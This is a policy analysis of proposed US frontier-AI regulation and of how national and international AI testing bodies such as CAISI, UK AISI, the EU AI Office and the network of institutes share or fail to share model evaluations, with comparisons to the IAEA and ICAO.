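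How a regulator is appointed may matter as much as which department houses it. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary and personally issue emergency orders. A president could easily influence both. If the regulator were instead confirmed by the Senate and had to publish recommendations before the secretary acted, there would at least be a public record when politicians overruled the experts.

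### Approval or disclosure

OpenAI publicly supported licensing powerful models in 2023, as CSIS notes, before political opinion turned against the idea and most state legislators settled for published safety frameworks. The idea has returned because of what models did in 2026. In September, a coalition that included Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute urged the Senate to let the government set binding standards and require independent audits. In its letter, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026), the coalition acknowledges that voluntary transparency was a step forward but says it reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

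Licensing keeps a model off the market until the developer satisfies the regulator, whereas a system of emergency orders lets it go ahead unless the regulator makes a case against it. A licensing office with too few testers has to delay safe models or approve dangerous ones after a cursory look. If an office that relies on emergency orders is understaffed, it won't notice some of the dangerous models.

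Khan argues that the approval gate in OpenAI's June proposal would be only as effective as the testing centre's ability to keep up with every frontier release. Khan considers liability for severe harm the part that would give the other duties consequences, and the hardest part to turn into a workable standard. CAISSI probably couldn't run a serious licensing scheme today on $10 million a year. It could start with a requirement that developers admit evaluators, and Congress could add an approval requirement later if the evaluators kept finding models that no one should have released.

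Developers usually use a model internally before releasing it, so licensing at the point of release would do little about the risks of internal use. For those risks, the SAFE draft's testing before internal use matters more than the choice between licensing and disclosure.

### Washington and the states

Developers generally want one federal rule instead of many state ones. If all fifty states required separate audits, each in its own format, safety staff would spend much of their time on paperwork. So far the burden is much lighter, because New York borrowed many of its definitions from California and developers can use similar documents for both.

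Each successive federal proposal has overridden less state law. The Great American AI Act draft would have displaced all state rules on developing models for three years. The July FRONTIER Act would have displaced only state rules on transparency about catastrophic risk, auditing and incident reporting for frontier models. The sponsor's summary says the bill would stop states from imposing "new" obligations, yet it lists existing laws in California, New York and Illinois among its targets. Federal safety frameworks would not have been due until a year after the bill passed, so if it had displaced the state laws at once, developers could have gone for months with no binding duty to publish a framework. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise praised the bill, asked Congress to keep state laws in force until the federal replacements were ready.

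None of the December versions overrides stronger state laws. The Office of Rep. Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls the SAFE proposal "a floor – not a ceiling". Leaving state laws in place makes companies less willing to support federal legislation, since its main benefit to them was a simpler set of rules. But four months after the Hugging Face disclosure, California had a plan to fix its incident definition and Congress had passed nothing. As long as states can respond that much faster, overriding their laws would leave the country worse prepared for the next incident. A reasonable compromise might be a common federal format for reports, which states could add to but not replace.

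### The case against a new regulator

Opponents argue that a regulator would slow American companies while their Chinese rivals carried on. RANE, a risk intelligence firm, warned that the June restrictions could help Chinese developers win foreign customers. The size of this disadvantage depends heavily on how long a review takes. If models keep improving at the pace METR most recently estimated, a rival's time horizon grows about 1.2-fold during a one-month review and 1.8-fold during a three-month one. A company could lose its lead during a three-month review, while a one-month review would be a minor setback.

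Good staffing would do a lot to keep reviews short. In 1992, after years of complaints about slow drug approvals, Congress let the Food and Drug Administration charge manufacturers fees to hire more reviewers. Typical approval times fell by roughly half within a decade. AI developers could pay similar fees, though a regulator funded by them may come to see the companies as its customers. Delays can also happen under the current arrangements. Anthropic lost 19 days to the June restrictions, with no statute setting out a review process and no way to know in advance how long the delay would last.

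The objection about political abuse is harder to answer. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, points out that a government that can block a developer's revenue can also demand concessions. The first concessions might serve the public, but a later administration could use the same power to control the political content that models produce. China's government already decides which AI products its citizens may use and what content those products may produce.

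This is a strong argument against discretionary licensing, because an official can punish a company just by delaying its application. It is weaker against the July FRONTIER Act, which would require the government to give written reasons and defend them before a judge. It also overlooks the power that presidents already have. The administration withdrew two models and delayed a third in a single month without any new law. People who fear political control of AI therefore have a reason to want a statute, provided it limits the government as well as the companies. For them, the most valuable part of the FRONTIER Act is the clause making emergency orders the exclusive remedy for imminent catastrophic risk, though an administration could try to get around it by citing a different risk.

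Companies could capture a regulator too. With so few developers, its staff would deal with the same people every week and might hope to work for them later. To prevent this among private verifiers, the July bill requires them to disclose their funding and prove their independence, and requires Congress's auditors to report on them every year. It has no comparable safeguards for the under secretary's office.

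Critics also warn that Congress will write today's understanding of AI into law and be unable to change it. Some supporters of the FRONTIER Act share this concern. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verifiers, likes the bill partly because it lets verifiers choose their own methods. A verifier would have to explain how its tests will keep up with new models, and would lose its licence if technology made those tests obsolete. The under secretary would review the rules on safety frameworks every year.

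That answers the objection for testing methods but not for the definitions that determine who gets tested, which are the parts most likely to become outdated. The clearest example is the compute threshold, which the under secretary can raise but not lower. Congress could fix this by allowing changes in both directions and adding a test based on what a model can do. Universities and small companies could then come under the rules without warning, so the change would need a notice period and an exemption for models that have shown no dangerous abilities.

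## How many bodies monitor AI, and how they are linked

From January 2027, an American developer with a new frontier model may have to deal with six public bodies: California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), New York's new office for frontier developers, CAISI, the National Security Agency, UK AISI and the EU AI Office. A new federal regulator could make seven. These bodies currently share little information with one another, and whether they are enough depends largely on how much they share.

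### What another body adds

None of the six bodies can do all the monitoring alone. Cal OES doesn't test models, UK AISI can't demand documents, and the AI Office's powers apply to models for the EU market.

A second body can also check the first one's results. In April 2026, UK AISI published a test of the hacking ability of a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* describes the preview as the first model to finish the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a network, which it did in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. If a second institute ran ten more attempts and also saw three successes, the range would narrow to about 12 to 54 percent. A different result might be even more useful, because it could mean that one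 team had found a better way to draw out the model's abilities.

Having several bodies also helps if one is weakened. UK AISI kept publishing after American officials reportedly told CAISSI to stop, and on December 1 it released *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The test used a simulated company network in which the designers had planted no route of attack, and OpenAI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards or let the testers do so. Both American models solved it, and Americans could learn this from the British institute.

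But the two institutes are poor backups for each other in one respect. Both get their most important models from the same few American companies, so a government that can cut off one institute's access can also cut off the other's.

### What it costs

Each new body tends to set its own reporting form and deadline. If a model broke into another company's network next year, its developer might have to report it to New York, California and the AI Office, with three different deadlines and three definitions of a reportable incident. The engineers best able to fill in the forms would also be the ones trying to contain the break-in. On October 9, President Trump's AI task force added a fourth demand when it said developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

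Adding monitoring bodies doesn't reliably close gaps, because legislators borrow from one another's laws. New York borrowed from California, for example, so an event that falls outside one state's law may well fall outside the other's.

Having more institutes could also leave each with fewer experts. If 200 people in the world could run a demanding test of a frontier model and were willing to work for a government, ten institutes could have 20 each, but 24 institutes would have about eight each. Egan and colleagues wanted 20 evaluation scientists for the American centre alone.

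The number of possible links grows faster than the number of bodies. Ten bodies form 45 pairs, and 24 form 276. Any two bodies that want to exchange confidential results have to agree on who may see them. A central hub would need only one agreement per member, but every member would then depend on the hub.

### Who heard about Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, to approved partners in Project Glasswing, an industry group it had formed around the original Mythos. Governments very much wanted to examine the model, and its route through the monitoring system shows how the links between bodies work in such a case.

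California had the strongest legal right to information, but not to the model itself. A quarterly risk summary covering July to September would have reached Cal OES only after the release, and no public arrangement requires CAISSI to send its test results to California.

In September, the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Politico's account, cited in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An administration official said the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. That aim is sensible for a model that is very good at hacking and would justify a short delay, but it is harder to see why a British laboratory testing the model would endanger American networks.

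UK AISI did not get access to Mythos 5.1 before its release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. Around the same time, the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. The difference may be because American officials had finished with one model and not the other, but they published no rule that would let outsiders check. On October 11, about six weeks after Mythos 5.1's release, the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had withdrawn its request.

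Other European bodies waited longer for access. In April, when UK AISI had already tested Mythos, Germany's cybersecurity agency had talked with Anthropic but had no access to test the model, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. When Mythos 5 returned on June 30 after the American restrictions, only pre-approved US government organisations and Glasswing participants received it, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. By the time the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got it in September, Anthropic had released its successor. ENISA's access came three months after that of the first selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026).

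European law may have played a small part in ENISA getting access. In the spring, a Commission spokesperson said the AI Office would make sure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. ENISA got access about five weeks after those powers began. But Anthropic was also widening access generally, so the timing is only weak evidence that the law helped.

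If UK AISI had received Mythos 5.1 early and found that the model could break into a kind of network that the previous version could not, the institute would presumably have told Anthropic and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It could also have told CAISSI, but no public rule required it to. Cal OES would have learned of the finding from Anthropic's next summary, if Anthropic included it, or from the news.

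### Twenty-four countries compared

The most detailed attempt to compare countries' preparations is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, published in November 2026 by the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of an annual event backed by the Chinese government. The project's leaders included Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. The writers came from Chinese universities and institutes and from the conference itself, and the contributors included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and foreign groups such as the British Standards Institution.

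The assessment covers 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income ones and three poorer ones. Researchers looked for public evidence on 130 yes-or-no items, such as whether a country has a national AI safety institute or has published a penalty against an AI product. They grouped the items into 22 indicators and the indicators into six dimensions. For each indicator, they placed a country in one of five tiers, from S (highest) to D (lowest), based on which specified combinations of items it met. They describe a country in either of the top two tiers as having "relatively stable arrangements".

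| Dimension | Share of the 24 countries with relatively stable arrangements |
|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | About two-thirds for setting standards; more than half for coordinating agencies and for laws and policies |
| Technical safety and evaluation | Nearly half for safety research; under 40 percent for adversarial testing; about a fifth for controls on deployment |
| Verification and compliance | Over 40 percent for disclosure and for independent verification; about a quarter for reporting incidents and sharing near misses |
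| Risk monitoring and response | About two-thirds for spotting risks; about 40 percent for emergency response and review |
| Accountability | About a third for managing AI agents' permissions; about a quarter for dividing responsibility; under 30 percent for cross-border recognition and enforcement |
| International coordination | More than half for joining international bodies; nearly 40 percent for public participation; under 30 percent for cross-border warnings and joint exercises |

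More than half of the 24 countries take part in international bodies, but about six have stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses (events that could have caused harm but didn't). At most seven have stable arrangements for warning other countries or practising a joint response.

Some of the gap between institutions and technical work comes from the scoring, though. A country can reach the second tier for standards by adopting an international AI standard, participating in the relevant international committee and publishing a work plan. To reach the second tier for deployment controls, its government must have actually suspended, withdrawn or restricted a system since 2024. A country with excellent powers but no reason to use them would not qualify. The assessment is therefore better for comparing countries on a single indicator than for comparing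 scores across indicators.

The high score for spotting risks also needs careful interpretation. It is based on items such as official risk lists, periodic reports and public warnings, all of which a country could have without ever testing a frontier model. None of the 130 items covers how many technical staff an institute employs or whether foreign developers give it models before release, so a five-person office and UK AISI both count as a national institute.

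Because the study relied on public documents, it couldn't count the contents of the American testing framework, which is unpublished. It also counted only rules that mention AI specifically, which leaves out a general cybersecurity law that might still require a company to report an AI break-in. The authors accept that failing to find evidence doesn't mean an arrangement is missing. They publish no overall country scores, tell readers not to treat the results as a ranking, and don't extend the findings to countries outside the sample.

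Even so, the low figure for incident sharing is easy to believe, since companies and governments repeatedly learned of break-ins late over the summer. The World Internet Conference recommends common reporting fields, named contacts in each country and joint exercises. It points to a reporting framework that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) proposed in February 2025, which countries could adapt to their own rules. Common reporting would also spare developers much of the duplicate paperwork.

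### The links that exist

The main link between national testers is a network of ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In late 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

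The network has done useful work on methods. Members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance on best practice, described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). It covers how to choose a test, how to get a model to perform at its best, what to record, and which settings must match before two institutes' results can be compared. If those settings differed, ten British attempts at a simulated attack couldn't be pooled with ten Japanese ones.

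Members have promised much less about sharing what they find. In its founding mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) said its members might share results from domestic evaluations "as appropriate". Each of the statement's four areas of work has a similar qualification. Canada's institute has since argued for being as transparent as possible about methods while withholding details that would help an attacker or spoil a test. This is a sound rule for publication, but institutes in different governments could often share more with each other than with the public.

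Some pairs of countries have cooperated more closely. Britain and the United States signed an agreement on testing in April 2024, and late that year their institutes published joint pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Such agreements can give testers access to the model itself, which the wider network can't. They last only as long as the company and both governments want them to, as the events of September showed.

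The United Nations covers a much broader range of AI issues. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, whom the General Assembly appointed in early 2026 over American objections. The panel published a preliminary report on July 1, and governments held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva a few days later. The panel can draw on published research and its members' expertise, but it cannot make a company hand over a model or internal test results.

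China is outside the network of institutes, so the institutes have no regular way to get information about Chinese models. Under China's own 2023 rules, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms before offering the service to the Chinese public. The government has since added rules on labelling AI-generated content, on chatbots that imitate people and on AI agents. The 2023 rules don't cover models that aren't offered to the public, so they miss internal deployment, much as Western rules do.

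Chinese research bodies also do some of the work that safety institutes do elsewhere. The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance maintains a safety benchmark. In July, Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published the second version of a framework for managing frontier risks. Foreign officials can read these documents but can't learn from them what a Chinese developer's unreleased model can do.

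In the same month, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose purposes include beneficial, safe and fair AI development. The World Internet Conference describes it as an intergovernmental organisation but does not mention any right to inspect models. It may become a second hub, for countries outside the Western network, and the two hubs would then need to be linked.

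| Link | What it can obtain | What it can't obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Network of institutes | Common methods, joint exercises, results that members choose to share | A model or result that a member or company withholds |
| Testing agreements | Unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards | Anything once the company or its government objects |
| UN panel and dialogue | Published research, the views of experts and governments | Company records and unreleased models |
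| Chinese regulators | Registrations and security assessments for public services | American developers' confidential results |

### A loose network or a scientific panel

In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) defend this untidy arrangement. They think consolidation would be premature because AI is changing quickly, its risks vary widely and no single government has the capacity to deal with all of them. Separate bodies can try different approaches, some of which will fail without bringing down the rest. They compare this to the internet, which routes traffic around a broken connection and has no central governing body.

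The comparison with routers overstates how easily institutes can share information. A router forwards messages automatically under rules that every other router follows, whereas an institute with an alarming test result must first consider its agreement with the company, its secrecy laws and its government's relations with the country that would receive the result. Kerry and colleagues also cite Metcalfe's law, under which a network's value is proportional to the square of its number of connection points. This is reasonable for telephones, because any two can be connected, but institutes share results "as appropriate", so most of the 45 possible links between them may carry very little information.

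The case for having several testing bodies has held up better. The pressure CAISSI reportedly faced might have silenced a single world testing body. For now, an eleventh institute would probably add less than an agreement among the existing ten to pass on serious warnings within a day.

A scientific panel's job, by contrast, is to establish what governments can agree is true. The *International AI Safety Report* is the most developed example. UK AISI and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide its secretariat. Bengio and colleagues list China, but not the United States, among the governments that nominated expert advisers, although several American developers reviewed drafts. The report has thus involved both Chinese experts and American companies, which the network of institutes hasn't managed to do.

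The report relies on published evidence, so nobody has to disclose secrets, but it is slow to produce. Planning for the 2026 edition began in February 2025, and the report came out a year later. It found that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. If the length of tasks agents could complete doubled every 3.6 months after publication, it had grown almost sevenfold by December. A panel like this can help governments agree on which dangers deserve attention, but it can't warn them about a particular model.

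Bengio and colleagues narrowed the latest edition to emerging risks partly to complement the new UN panel. This is a good example of how two overlapping bodies can avoid duplicating work.

### An agency like the nuclear one

UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's Sam Altman are among those who have called for a much stronger body, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), as Kerry and colleagues note. The IAEA, founded in 1957, sends inspectors into nuclear facilities around the world.

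The agency's access comes from a bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to build them, and in return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will pursue disarmament. Each of these countries must declare its nuclear material to the agency. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, compare the results with the plant's records, and leave seals and cameras in place. They aim to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, and to do so within about a month if the plutonium is ready for use.

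Inspecting only what countries declared turned out to be a mistake. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at sites they had been visiting. A 1997 protocol, now in force in more than 140 countries, lets them visit undeclared sites too, usually with 24 hours' notice. The agency can't punish a country that refuses, but its board can report the case to the UN Security Council, where any of five nuclear powers can veto a response. North Korea refused a special inspection in 1993, announced in 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a bomb in 2006.

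The IAEA's inspection system is surprisingly cheap. The agency's regular budget is a little over €400 million a year, and somewhat more than a third of it goes to inspections and related work. That share is about twice UK AISI's present budget, and it covers most of the world. An AI agency would have far fewer companies to visit but would pay much more for each inspector and for computing power. Member governments fund the IAEA according to a fixed scale, so a company can't withhold its fee after a bad report. The United States pays about a quarter, which gives it considerable influence.

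The comparison shows that rivals can accept foreign inspectors for decades if the inspectors have a defined task, a permanent technical staff and a legal right to enter. Such inspectors also give countries without large intelligence services evidence that doesn't come from a superpower.

The comparison with nuclear monitoring is most misleading about who gets inspected. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's strict rules apply to countries without nuclear weapons. The United States, China and the other recognised nuclear powers accept inspections only at civilian facilities they offer. If governments applied this arrangement to AI, inspectors would have full access to countries that have no frontier developer, but would see only what the United States and China chose to show them. An AI agency would need to start with the countries that face the lightest nuclear inspection rules.

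Neither the United States nor China is likely to volunteer for international oversight. Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, argues that the United States has no incentive to constrain its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home. It also argues that China can't accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. Chatham House thinks a lasting system may emerge only after a crisis makes inaction more harmful than cooperation.

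AI also has no equivalent to the 8 kilograms of plutonium. Chips come closest, which is why the treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute counts them. But a quantity of computing power doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of danger, because the training compute needed for a given ability falls every year, whereas plutonium stays dangerous in the same way for thousands of years. The nuclear agency also gained the right to look for undeclared activity only four decades after its founding.

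Civil aviation may be a better starting point. The International Civil Aviation Organization checks how well each government oversees aviation safety, but leaves inspecting airlines to that government. An AI equivalent could examine whether CAISSI or a Chinese regulator had enough staff, tested the models it claimed to test and followed up on its findings, without needing access to a model's weights. It would be weaker than an IAEA for AI because other countries would have to trust the national regulator's findings. They might reasonably hesitate if that regulator reported informally to politicians who wanted their own country's companies to win.

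### Countries with no frontier developer

Most countries will never have a frontier developer, but their banks, hospitals and electricity companies will use frontier models. Their governments depend on tests by others, which can stop or slow down for reasons unrelated to those countries. Chatham House finds that many poorer countries put access to AI infrastructure ahead of rules of their own. That's understandable when only one supplier can provide the technology, but it makes asking that supplier hard questions awkward.

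Even rich countries are in this position. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* finds that companies didn't withhold or delay any publicly released model in either place in the first five months of 2026, but released several specialised models only to selected organisations. It suggests that American national security concerns may now limit European access more than regulation does. The EU has a large market and a law to support its requests. Kenya has neither, though it belongs to the network of institutes. Only eight of the 24 countries that the World Internet Conference assessed have a national institute in the network, and Germany and Italy take part through the EU. India, Brazil and Indonesia are among the countries outside it.

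These countries can still do part of the work themselves. Singapore's institute has set out how to test a whole AI system in realistic conditions, including the tools and data around the model. A government can test a hospital's triage assistant or a bank's payment agent this way without the developer's permission, and in languages that American testers rarely use. France's institute advises testers with few resources to start from the decision their results will inform, and to run a light test first to see if a deeper one is worthwhile. A small agency might check whether a particular AI agent can move money without approval, and leave testing for biological weapons risks to a body with a laboratory.

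Smaller institutes can't produce an early warning about an unreleased model, but a larger institute could give them one with very little effort. If UK AISI found that a new model could break into a common type of electricity control system, it could tell every member of the network which systems needed attention and keep the method secret. A utility in Nairobi could start checking its equipment that week, without access to the model.
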